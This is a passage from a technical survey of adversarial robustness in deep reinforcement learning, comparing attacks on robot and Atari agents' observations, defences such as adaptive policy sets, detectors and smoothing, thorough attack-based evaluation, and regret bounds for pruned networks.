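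They get around the difficulty by comparing the agent only with a finite set of K policies. The agent chooses among them with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices with changing rewards:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all K policies.
2. At the start of each episode, it draws a policy and plays it to the end.
3. It divides the return by the probability of having drawn that policy and adds the result to the policy's running total.
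4. It sets each policy's new probability in proportion to exp(η × total), where η controls how fast it adapts.

The division corrects for how rarely the agent tries some policies. A policy with a 20% chance of selection gets five times its return when selected and nothing otherwise, so its total is right on average.

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode against the best of K policies is at most 2H√(K log K / T), where H is the number of steps per episode and T is the number of episodes. With five policies, this bound is 20% of the largest possible return after 800 episodes and falls to 1% after about 320,000. The set may also lack a good policy for some attacker, and that shortfall comes on top of the regret.

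Training builds the set by repeatedly searching for a new policy and an attacker against which that policy beats every existing one by as much as possible. The attacker need not be the strongest one, because its purpose is to expose a weakness in the set. The search stops when the largest improvement is small enough. Liu and colleagues call a policy non-dominated if no random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker.

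The search always ends, but the set of policies can be enormous. In one task with two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short against some attacker, but the proven shortfall is only a quarter of one step's reward, which hardly matters over 1,000 steps.

On the simulated robots, Liu and colleagues used five policies. The table compares their agent with WocaR, and the attacked column gives the lowest return under random noise, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD:

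| Task | WocaR, clean | WocaR, attacked | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,652 | 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The adaptive agent had higher clean and attacked returns in every task. Extra training may account for some of the gain, especially on Walker2d, where the first policy trained for 2.5 million steps. Each later policy continued from its predecessor for another 1.25 million, so the fifth had trained for 7.5 million steps in total. Liu and colleagues put the total training time at about twice that of WocaR or PA-ATLA.

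The agent also needs time to adapt after deployment. Against a fixed attacker, it took up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot could fall hundreds of times before it adapts.

A changing attacker makes adaptation harder. The regret bound still holds, but it compares the agent with one fixed policy. If the attacker is present in half the episodes, B averages 1,950 and A averages 1,750. An agent that always knew when to switch would average 2,250, so an agent can have zero regret and still average 300 points less. An attacker could also wait until the agent has settled on A, then attack.

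Liu and colleagues tested the adaptive agent on Ant against attackers that switched between PA-AD and no attack, either at fixed intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes or at random. The agent kept a higher average return than WocaR and PA-ATLA throughout. However, the attackers did not time their attacks to exploit the agent's current choice.

### Detecting and repairing false observations

Another approach is to keep the ordinary policy and repair its input. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained two extra networks, a detector and a denoiser, in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its output differs too much from the latest observation, it signals an attack, and the policy receives the denoiser's estimate of the true observation instead. The researchers trained the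 denoiser by attacking recorded observations, so no robot had to act under attack.

The policies kept 91% to 100% of their clean return on five simulated robots, because the detector was right at least 95% of the time when there was no attack. At 95%, it still raises about 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps, but the denoiser's estimates are usually close enough for the robot to continue.

Protection under attack was less consistent. Xiong and colleagues tested two policies on each robot, and the lowest attacked return was higher than that of an ATLA-trained agent in five of the ten cases. With a PPO policy on Ant, the lowest attacked return was 1,042, compared with 3,765 for ATLA.

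An attacker that knows about the defence can choose false observations that look normal to the detector. When Xiong and colleagues tried such attacks, the return fell by up to 28% relative to the same defence under the original attacks, but it rose in more than half of the 40 tests. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so these increases show that the informed attacks were not the strongest possible, and the true loss may be well above 28%. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two published detectors catch some newer observation attacks much less often than older ones.

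No detector can catch a false observation that is just as plausible as the truth, given everything the agent has seen. Video games are easier to defend in this respect, because speckled noise doesn't occur in normal frames. Sun and Zheng combined the pessimistic rule with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean up the screen in Pong. Without an attacker, the agent scored 19.9, compared with 21 for an ordinary network. Under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, it scored 19.3. The diffusion model alone scored 18.8, so it accounted for most of the defence's effect. It was slow to run, and a faster version scored 20.8 without an attacker and 18.2 under the same attack.

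*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) tests a diffusion model on simulated robots, but with random noise instead of an attacker.

Detection may also come too late. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method for detecting an attacker that stands between the agent and the environment. If the agent has a certain information advantage, the method detects the attack with few false alarms, even if the attacker switches on and off. The guarantee holds only in the long run, but a hopping robot can fall within a few steps.

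### Smoothing a policy with noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds noise to the agent's observations. If this noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the policy receives almost the same distribution of inputs with or without the attack.

This gives a guarantee for the whole episode. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let B be the attacker's total budget, defined as the square root of the sum of all its squared changes. If the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it does so with probability at least

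Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 78% if B is half of σ and 61% if B equals σ. The guarantee covers attackers that adapt to what the agent has done so far.

More noise therefore strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent's observations less accurate. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that too much noise lowers the reward.

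The guarantee weakens quickly in long tasks, because B grows with the square root of the number of steps. In Hopper, an attacker that shifts all 11 observations by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps uses a total budget of about 7.9. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise nearly eight times as large as the normal variation in the observations, so the agent could barely use them. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for Pong by ending the game after one point, or about 100 steps, but these did not extend to a full game.

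Smoothing can be costly even with moderate noise. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, compared adding noise only at test time with training the agent to cope with it. Their deep Q-networks kept their original weights and learned to use a denoiser, while their PPO agents trained directly with noise. The table averages normalised scores over three Atari games for the Q-networks and over Hopper and Walker2d for PPO:

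| Agent | Clean | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network, ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Q-network, noise at test time only | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| Q-network, trained denoiser | 0.989 | 0.377 |
| PPO, ordinary | 0.870 | 0.132 |
| PPO, noise at test time only | 0.783 | 0.138 |
| PPO, trained with noise | 0.929 | 0.226 |
| PPO, SA regularisation | 0.800 | 0.266 |
| PPO, SA regularisation and training with noise | 0.840 | 0.604 |

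Adding noise only at test time lowered clean return and gave almost no protection. Training with noise restored nearly all of the lost clean return for the Q-networks, and the PPO agents trained with noise had higher clean returns than their ordinary counterparts. The remaining drawback is extra computation, because the agent runs its network on many noisy copies of the observation for each decision. It then takes the most common action in Atari or the median torque on a robot.

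The Q-networks' measured protection depends heavily on whether the attacker accounts for the noise. A standard gradient attack cut their average score by 24%, but a version that added similar noise while searching for a false observation cut it by 62%. On RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under the standard attack and to 0 under the adapted one. Sun, Gao and Weng found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack on the PPO agents.

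## What strong attacks reveal about the measured frontier

A measured frontier depends on how hard the experimenter attacked each agent. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a test that used 6 to 14 times as many attacker settings as earlier papers did. They compared their own method, Advis, with SA regularisation, RADIAL, WocaR, ATLA and PA-ATLA on three of the four usual tasks. Every agent had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps, with three training runs per method.

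The attackers were RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, all of which must be trained. Each has settings, such as learning rates, that affect how much harm it does. Andam and colleagues tried every combination on a grid, which gave 144 combinations for RS, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD. With three seeds for each combination, every agent faced 2,328 attackers. The SA-RL and PA-AD attackers each trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agents did. Testing the six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, or nearly a year on a single core.

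Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest attacked return. Bold marks methods that no other method in the table dominates on that task.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | **5,666 / −89** | 3,317 / 596 | **6,403 / 185** |
| ATLA | **5,401 / 343** | 3,261 / 869 | **6,132 / 222** |
| SA regularisation | **4,903 / 3,796** | **3,555 / 1,129** | **6,129 / 401** |
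| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | **5,781 / 1,624** |
| Advis | **4,781 / 4,111** | **2,600 / 1,569** | **4,627 / 2,155** |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |

### What robustness costs along the frontier

The amount of clean return given up for robustness varies a great deal between tasks. On HalfCheetah it is small. SA regularisation has 763 points less clean return than WocaR but 3,885 points more worst-case return. Advis has 122 points less clean return than SA regularisation and 315 points more worst-case return.

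On Hopper, the same move from SA regularisation to Advis lowers clean return by 955 points and raises attacked return by only 440. On Walker2d, moving from WocaR to PA-ATLA lowers clean return by 622 points and raises attacked return by 1,439, but moving from PA-ATLA to Advis lowers clean return by another 1,154 points and raises attacked return by 531.

The trade-off between clean and attacked return determines how common attacks must be before the more robust agent has the higher average return. On HalfCheetah, Advis overtakes SA regularisation when the strongest attacker is present in more than about 28% of episodes. The threshold is about 68% on Hopper, and it is also about 68% for Advis to overtake PA-ATLA on Walker2d.

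How much attacked return a method gains by giving up clean return also depends on the attack budget. On Hopper, Advis had 955 points less clean return than SA regularisation. Under RS attacks, it led by 640 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 37 at 0.1.

Whether a method is on the frontier sometimes depends on a small difference. ATLA is on the Walker2d frontier only because its clean return is 3 points higher than SA regularisation's, and three training runs are too few to confirm so small a difference. RADIAL is off the HalfCheetah frontier because Advis beats it on both measures, by a clear 727 points in clean return but only 83 in worst-case return.

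### Paying without becoming robust

Seven of the 18 entries in the table are dominated, so some methods lose clean return without gaining robustness. On HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA's clean return is 609 points lower than SA regularisation's, and its worst-case return is 1,862 points lower. On Hopper, SA regularisation has higher clean and worst-case returns than RADIAL, WocaR and both ATLA methods.

RADIAL on Walker2d is the most extreme case. Its clean return is less than half of WocaR's and just over half of PA-ATLA's, and its worst-case return is a third of PA-ATLA's. A low clean return may therefore just mean that training went badly, so it is not evidence that an agent is robust.

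A small robustness gap can also be misleading. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL lost only 26 points under attack, by far the smallest gap on that task, but Advis had a higher return both with and without an attacker.

### Why weak tests hide the cost

An attacker that does severe damage to one agent may have little effect on another. To measure this, Andam and colleagues ran all 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the most damaging 5% for each defence, about 22 settings. Pairs of these lists had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that shared four settings would have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1.

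An experimenter who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses the settings on others will therefore underestimate the damage to those other agents. This could easily favour a new method if its designers tuned the attacks on older methods. Earlier papers used between 30 and 216 attackers and often did not report which settings were tried.

The type of attack matters as well. RS produced the lowest score for 10 of the 18 entries, SA-RL for seven and PA-AD for only one. In earlier tests on ordinary PPO agents, RS had done less damage than either SA-RL or PA-AD on most tasks. An experimenter who dropped RS on that evidence would have drawn a different frontier here, as the Walker2d scores show:

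| Walker2d agent | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Without RS, PA-ATLA's lowest score would have been 3,737 and Advis's 2,155, so PA-ATLA, which also has the higher clean return, would have dominated Advis. PA-ATLA trains against a PA-AD attacker, so it may have learned to resist that kind of attacker while remaining vulnerable to RS, which searches for false observations differently.

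A thorough test does not always have to be this large. Andam and colleagues also attacked the PA-ATLA agents with batches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly drawn RS settings. No batch beat the full grid, but the larger ones came close.

### Averages and collapses

When an agent is tested against hundreds of attackers, its mean and median scores can both hide very low scores against some of them. Andam and colleagues compared five agents across the 432 PA-AD settings. The agent with the best mean and median collapsed almost completely under some attackers, while another agent never collapsed but ranked lower on both measures.

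They therefore also report a tail average, conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average return over the most damaging fraction α of attackers. If R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ Rₙ are the returns under n attackers, sorted from lowest to highest, and k = αn is a whole number, then

CVaR_α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

With k = 1 this is the lowest return, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

In a hypothetical example, agents P and Q face the same 100 attackers. Two of the attackers cut P's return to 200, and the other 98 leave it at 4,000. Q earns 2,000 against all of them.

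| Measure | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 200 | 2,000 |
| CVaR at 2% | 200 | 2,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2,480 | 2,000 |
| Mean | 3,924 | 2,000 |

Q is better at the 2% level and P at the 5% level. The ranking also changed with the level on Walker2d, where Advis had the higher CVaR up to about 2% and SA regularisation had the higher CVaR from there to 10%, the highest level tested. SA regularisation also had the higher clean return, so it dominated Advis at the 5% level. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the higher CVaR at every level from 1% to 10%.

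Andam and colleagues recommend choosing α according to how much harm a rare failure would do. The choice also depends on the attacker. An attacker who can copy the agent and practice in a simulator will try many settings and keep the most damaging one, so the lowest return is the right measure. CVaR at 5% or 10% is closer to what a less carefully tuned attack achieves.

Each score is also an average over episodes. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and took the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters and can be far from the expected return. Under the strongest attack on Walker2d, SA regularisation scored 401, but the standard deviation across episodes was 2,097, so a minority of episodes probably earned several thousand points. If 80% of episodes earned 400 and 20% earned 5,500, the interquartile mean would be 400 and the standard deviation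 2,040, but the ordinary mean would be 1,420. The interquartile mean can also exclude falls that happen in fewer than a quarter of episodes.

### The same methods in another comparison

SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR also appear in the paper that introduced BARPO, by Li and colleagues, with the same attack budgets. Their results, again clean return followed by lowest attacked return, were:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
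|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 4,780 / 1,443 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 4,739 / 1,327 | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 4,723 / 2,270 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR has the highest worst-case return in Li's results, followed by SA regularisation and then RADIAL. Andam's results reverse this order. On Hopper, SA regularisation comes first in both papers, but the order of the other two differs.

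The larger number of attackers doesn't explain this. SA regularisation kept 3,796 points on HalfCheetah against Andam's 2,328 attackers but only 1,443 in Li's smaller test. Adding attackers to a test can only lower an agent's minimum, so the agents themselves probably differ. There are plenty of reasons why they might:

- **Code.** Li and colleagues ran the official code for each older method, while Andam and colleagues rewrote all of them. The new versions correct SA regularisation's noisy search and WocaR's fixed training budget, both described earlier. The new RADIAL uses the loss printed in its paper, which the official code does not.
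- **Extra penalties.** Earlier papers often added the SA penalty to other methods. Andam and colleagues left it out, to see what each method achieves alone. If they also removed the weighted SA penalty that belongs to WocaR's own loss, that would help to explain its collapse.
- **Simulator.** Andam and colleagues used version 5 of the tasks. They report that the older code depends on version 2, which nobody maintains any more.
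- **Training time.** RADIAL trained for 4 million steps in Li's comparison on these three tasks and for 2 million in Andam's.
- **Choice of agent.** Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median one. Andam and colleagues searched for the most robust settings and trained three agents with them.
- **Attacks.** Li and colleagues used random noise, the critic-guided attack, MAD and RS to pick the median agent, and ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on that agent. They averaged over 50 episodes.

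Even within Andam's code, the order of RADIAL and SA regularisation can change with the learning algorithm. With A3C, an older alternative to PPO, RADIAL scored 1,726 under RS on Walker2d and SA regularisation 714. With PPO, RADIAL scored 543 and SA regularisation 803.

Two findings hold in both papers. RADIAL has the lowest clean return on Walker2d and is dominated there. SA regularisation is older than RADIAL and WocaR, but neither they nor ordinary PPO dominates it on any task where the papers compare them. BARPO does dominate it on two of Li's tasks.

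### What the table leaves out

Andam's return table has no row for ordinary PPO, so it shows how clean return differs between robust methods but not how much robust training itself lowers it. The PPO scores in Li's paper are not a suitable baseline. Ordinary PPO earned 4,662 on Walker2d there, less than four of Andam's six robust agents. Andam's WocaR agent scored 1,741 points higher than that, and differences in the code and simulator are a more likely cause than WocaR training.

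The table also shows only one point for each method, although different settings of the same method can produce different agents. On Ant, raising BARPO's robustness weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered its clean return from 5,596 to 5,024 and raised its worst-case return from 439 to 2,825. A method that is dominated at the setting in the table might therefore be on the frontier at another.

Andam and colleagues also selected for robustness. Among agents with acceptable clean returns, they used 20 random attackers to discard the fragile ones, then kept the setting that did best against the full set of attackers. This selection may explain part of Advis's large loss of clean return on Hopper.

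The selection also removes agents with poor clean returns, which hides how often each method produces them. The published scores are probably slightly too high, because they come from the same attackers used to make the final selection. New attackers might expose weaknesses that the selection could not screen for.

The number of settings tried also differed. The published grid for WocaR contains 324 combinations, compared with at most 72 for SA regularisation, so a smaller search doesn't explain WocaR's poor result.

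### Earlier evidence from physical robots

Before these comparisons, researchers had found a large loss of clean performance in robots trained by supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with correct answers instead of from reward. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person, using a network that turned laser distance readings into movement commands. An attacker could make the ordinary version of the network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it.

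The researchers trained three other versions with a guarantee against this, using bounds on the network's outputs as RADIAL does. Under the mildest guarantee, the network could not drive forward when three neighbouring laser beams measured less than 20 cm. The two stricter guarantees applied when just one beam did, and the strictest also covered a wider range of readings from the other beams. With accurate readings, the ordinary network succeeded in all seven test scenarios, and the guaranteed networks succeeded in five, four and none, from mildest to strictest.

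A second network recognised hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. Adversarial training with a budget of one step on the 256-step colour scale lowered its clean accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8%, but the robot misread two gestures during the tests with or without this training. With a budget of two steps, accuracy fell to 71.9% and the robot misread 18 gestures. Lower accuracy on single images may therefore leave performance on the whole task unchanged or make it much worse.

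*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 456 models, tested whether larger networks and newer training methods remove the tradeoff. On a simulated driving task, most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network trained with a large attack budget could drive safely, although larger networks performed better. Adversarial training also caused more crashes in autumn scenes, which were absent from the training data.

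The researchers concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gains from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. Their gesture results were better than this suggests. The largest network, with 304 million parameters, had a clean accuracy of 85.9% after ordinary training and 88.9% after the best adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack, measured on other images, rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The robust network showed no measurable loss of clean accuracy, except in comparison with a much smaller, ordinarily trained network, which reached 94.1% without an attack and 0.8% under attack.

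These networks learned from fixed examples, and the driving and following tests used accurate inputs. The studies therefore measure how robust training affects clean performance, but not how much return the robots would keep under a sustained attack.

### Robust to one change, fragile to another

Training against small, targeted changes can also make an agent more sensitive to other changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by SA regularisation and RADIAL. It tested them under simple changes to the game screen that require no knowledge of the agent's network, such as changing its brightness, rotating it slightly or blurring it.

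The clearest result was for brightness, where adding anything between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz found the same pattern over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and image-compression artefacts.

Another set of results, which used one fixed strength for each change, is mixed. Most of the changes removed nearly all of every agent's score on Pong and BankHeist, so they did not show which agents were more robust. Blurring did show a difference, but in the other direction. On BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost 98% of its achievable score and the SA-regularised agent lost 0.3%. Korkmaz had set the strengths in earlier tests on ordinary agents and did not adjust them for the robust ones.

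Korkmaz attributes the fragility to the kind of image detail that each change affects. Targeted attacks mostly add fine, speckled patterns, while a brightness change alters the whole image. Training against the first may leave the network more exposed to the second. The size of the change probably matters too. Atari defences usually train with a budget of 1/255 of the pixel range, so if pixel values run from 0 to 255, adding 3.1 is about three times that budget. The result is consistent with the agents' robustness within the budget, but it shows a drawback that a plot of clean and worst-case return leaves out.

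Korkmaz also cites 2021 work that found that adversarially trained agents learn inaccurate values for actions other than the best one. A greedy agent can still earn a high clean return as long as the best action has the highest estimated value. An agent that uses the pessimistic rule would be more exposed to these errors, because it compares the lowest value of each action.

Later papers extend the criticism. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) reviews evidence that attackers can fool adversarially trained agents without access to their networks, and that these agents cope less well with unfamiliar conditions than ordinary ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the point about unfamiliar conditions, and Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*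 also reports that ordinary agents withstand natural changes better. Much of this evidence comes from the same researcher. Much of it also comes from agents that see images, so the effect may differ in size in robots that read joint angles.

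## Splitting attacked regret into task, compression and robustness terms

A pruned agent may get a low return under attack because training produced a mediocre policy, because pruning removed weights that the policy needed, or because the attacker is fooling a policy that otherwise works well. The worst-case return alone doesn't distinguish these causes. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley and colleagues split the total loss exactly into one term for each cause. They then derived an upper bound on the total and interpreted it as exposing a fundamental trade-off between performance and robustness, but the bound doesn't prove that such a trade-off exists.

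### Clean and attacked regret

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of some comparison policy, written π̄. Let J be a policy's clean return and J̃ its worst-case return. Then

clean regret = J(π̄) − J(π)

attacked regret = J(π̄) − J̃(π)

The comparison policy's clean return appears in both lines. It therefore cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves the robustness gap J(π) − J̃(π). So for any comparison policy,

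attacked regret = clean regret + robustness gap

Both kinds of regret describe a single finished policy, unlike the regret of the adaptive agent described earlier, which adds up over many episodes.

Pruning adds a third policy to the calculation. Let θ stand for the unpruned network's weights and θ′ for the weights after pruning. Adding and subtracting the clean returns of both networks gives

J(π̄) − J̃(θ′) = [J(π̄) − J(θ)] + [J(θ) − J(θ′)] + [J(θ′) − J̃(θ′)]

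The first bracket, the task term, is the clean regret of the unpruned policy. The second, the compression term, is the clean return lost by pruning. The third, the robustness term, is the gap between the pruned policy's clean and worst-case returns. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any network, pruning method or attacker.

Suppose the comparison policy has a clean return of 3,700, the unpruned policy 3,400 and the pruned policy 3,300, and the pruned policy's return falls to 1,500 under the strongest attack. The attacked regret is then 3,700 − 1,500 = 2,200, which splits into a task term of 300, a compression term of 100 and a robustness term of 1,800.

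These numbers don't yet show whether pruning helped, because that depends on how the unpruned policy does under attack. If its worst-case return is 1,000, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Task | Compression | Robustness | Attacked regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 300 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Pruned | 300 | 100 | 1,800 | 2,200 |

Pruning lowered clean return by 100 points and narrowed the gap between clean and attacked return by 600, so attacked regret fell by 500. If the pruned policy's attacked return were only 1,000, the gap would still be 100 points narrower than before pruning, but attacked regret would stay at 2,700.

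Measuring the task and compression terms requires no attacks, so finding a stronger attacker changes only the robustness term and the total.

### The split applied to Hopper

For an unpruned agent, the compression term is zero, leaving only the task and robustness terms. The table shows this two-term split for the Hopper returns from Li and colleagues' BARPO paper. The comparison policy is BARPO, which has a clean return of 3,684.

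| Method | Clean return | Worst-case return | Clean regret | Robustness gap | Attacked regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 | 79 | 603 | 3,002 | 3,605 |
| Maximin training | 2,101 | 1,001 | 1,583 | 1,100 | 2,683 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 | 993 | 430 | 2,261 | 2,691 |
| Maximin with standard term | 3,699 | 1,130 | −15 | 2,569 | 2,554 |
| BARPO | 3,684 | 1,340 | 0 | 2,344 | 2,344 |

With a fixed comparison policy, attacked regret ranks the agents in the same order as worst-case return, so it adds information only when split into its terms. Maximin training and RADIAL differ in attacked regret by only 8 points, far less than the sampling error. But well over half of the maximin agent's regret is present without an attack, compared with about a sixth of RADIAL's.

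The difference matters as soon as some episodes are free of attacks. If the strongest attacker is present in a fraction q of episodes, an agent's average regret is

clean regret + q × robustness gap

If a fraction q of episodes are attacked, average regret is 430 + 2,261q for RADIAL and 1,583 + 1,100q for maximin training. RADIAL has the lower average regret unless more than 99% of episodes are attacked. Even ordinary PPO, which has by far the highest attacked regret in the table, has lower average regret than maximin training when fewer than about 52% of episodes are attacked.

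The split also suggests what to improve in each agent. The maximin agent's main problem is its poor clean return, which fits the earlier evidence that its training stops at mediocre policies. PPO and BARPO lose most of their return to the attacker. BARPO's clean regret is zero only because it is the comparison policy. The maximin agent with the standard term has negative clean regret because it scored 15 points higher than BARPO. A better comparison policy would raise every agent's clean regret by the same amount and leave the gaps and the ranking unchanged.

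### From action probabilities to return

Evaluating the identity requires measured returns. To predict the effect of pruning from the network itself, Pedley and colleagues replaced the compression and robustness terms with upper bounds. Both bounds are based on the same reasoning, that a change in the weights or the observation changes the policy's output, which changes its action probabilities and therefore the return.

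They measure the change in action probabilities by total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions:

D(P, Q) = max over sets E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

With a finite number of actions, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. If a policy turns left with probability 0.7 when its observation is accurate and 0.5 when it is false, and turns right otherwise, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no actions.

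To see how this limits the change in return, imagine running two policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose different actions as rarely as possible. If the distance between them is at most D in every state, the chance that they part ways at any given step is at most D. By step t, counting from zero, they have had t + 1 chances to part, so the probability that they have done so is at most (t + 1)D. Once they have parted, their rewards can differ by at most 2R_max per step, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The discounted total of these differences is at most

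Σₜ γᵗ × (t + 1)D × 2R_max = 2R_max D / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the policies can choose different actions at any step, and the other because the effects of a different action can last for the rest of the episode.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves the same limit under a weaker condition. D only has to be the average distance over the states the first policy visits, with later visits discounted like later rewards. A policy can therefore react strongly in a rarely visited state without greatly raising the limit.

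Zhang and colleagues based the 2020 bound given earlier on this theorem, and Pedley and colleagues reused its constant:

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max

The value of α that Zhang and colleagues printed is slightly too small because it omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the term for the change in immediate rewards. Restoring the factor gives α = 2R_max/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, α rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times R_max, an increase of 1%.

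A simple task shows that the printed constant can fail. An agent earns 1 at every step until it slips, and −1 at every step from then on. Suppose it never slips with accurate observations, but an attack gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of slipping at each step. With γ = 0.99, the attack lowers its value by 0.1998. The limit on this loss is 0.1980 with the printed constant and 0.2 with the corrected one. The loss almost reaches the corrected limit because one wrong action has permanent consequences, like a fall in Hopper.

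The correction hardly matters in practice, because the constant is very large with or without it. When γ = 0.99, discounted returns lie between −100R_max and 100R_max, so no change of policy can reduce the return by more than 200R_max. The bound α × D exceeds 200R_max once the average distance passes about 1%, and beyond that point it gives no information.

The exact identity holds for both discounted and undiscounted returns, but these bounds apply only to discounted returns. For example, an agent that earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted return of 3,000 but a discounted return of about 300.

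### A bound on the robustness term

For the robustness term, the two policies in the comparison are the same network with accurate and with false observations. Pedley and colleagues bound its gap in three steps:

1. The attacker moves the observation by at most ε.
2. The policy's mean torques then move by at most L̃ε, where L̃ is the surrogate sensitivity bound.
3. The distribution over actions moves by at most cL̃ε in total variation distance, where c depends on how random the policy is.

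Multiplying by α turns the last figure into a limit on lost return, so the robustness gap is at most αcL̃ε.

L̃ is the product of the norms of each layer's weights. The norm is usually the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but another norm replaces it where that norm is smaller. Pruning a fixed network can't increase L̃.

The constant c comes from the normal distribution. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between them is

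2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≤ d/(σ√(2π))

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so c = 1/(σ√(2π)). The experiments used σ = 0.1, which makes c about 4. If the mean torque shifts by 0.05, for instance, the exact distance is 0.197 and the limit is 0.199. A more random policy has a smaller c, because its action distributions overlap more after a shift of the same size.

The proof limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the observation, but the experiments limit the change to each number separately. In Hopper, shifting all 11 numbers by 0.075 gives a change of length 0.25, so ε in the formula has to be 0.25.

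For policies that choose from a short list of actions, the paper uses c = 1/4, which is too small by a factor of √2. If such a policy gives two actions equal scores, changing the scores by +0.1 and −0.1 changes each probability by about 0.050, but the published constant allows only 0.035. This doesn't affect the robot experiments, where the policies are normal distributions.

### A bound on the compression term

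In the compression term, the weights change but the observation stays accurate. The bound depends on two quantities, one of which is ‖Δθ‖, the size of the weight change. For plain pruning, ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Removing 2,000 weights gives ‖Δθ‖ = 0.45 if each has size 0.01 and 4.5 if each has size 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it gives the smallest possible ‖Δθ‖ for a given number of removals.

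The other quantity is the path-averaged sensitivity, S, which measures how strongly the network's output reacts to changes in its weights. Pedley and colleagues define it along a straight line from the pruned network to the unpruned one, as though someone were gradually turning the removed weights back up. At each point φ on this line:

- The Jacobian matrix J_φ(s) gives the rate of change of every output with respect to every weight, for a given state s.
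- Its operator norm is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the weights, in any direction.
- The root-mean-square of these norms over the states that the unpruned policy visits gives one number for that point.

Averaging along the line gives

S = ∫₀¹ √(average over s of ‖J_φ(t)(s)‖²) dt, with φ(t) = θ′ + t(θ − θ′)

The average change in the policy's output is then at most S‖Δθ‖. As before, c converts this change to a change in action probabilities, and α converts that to a change in return. Pruning therefore lowers the clean return by at most αcS‖Δθ‖.

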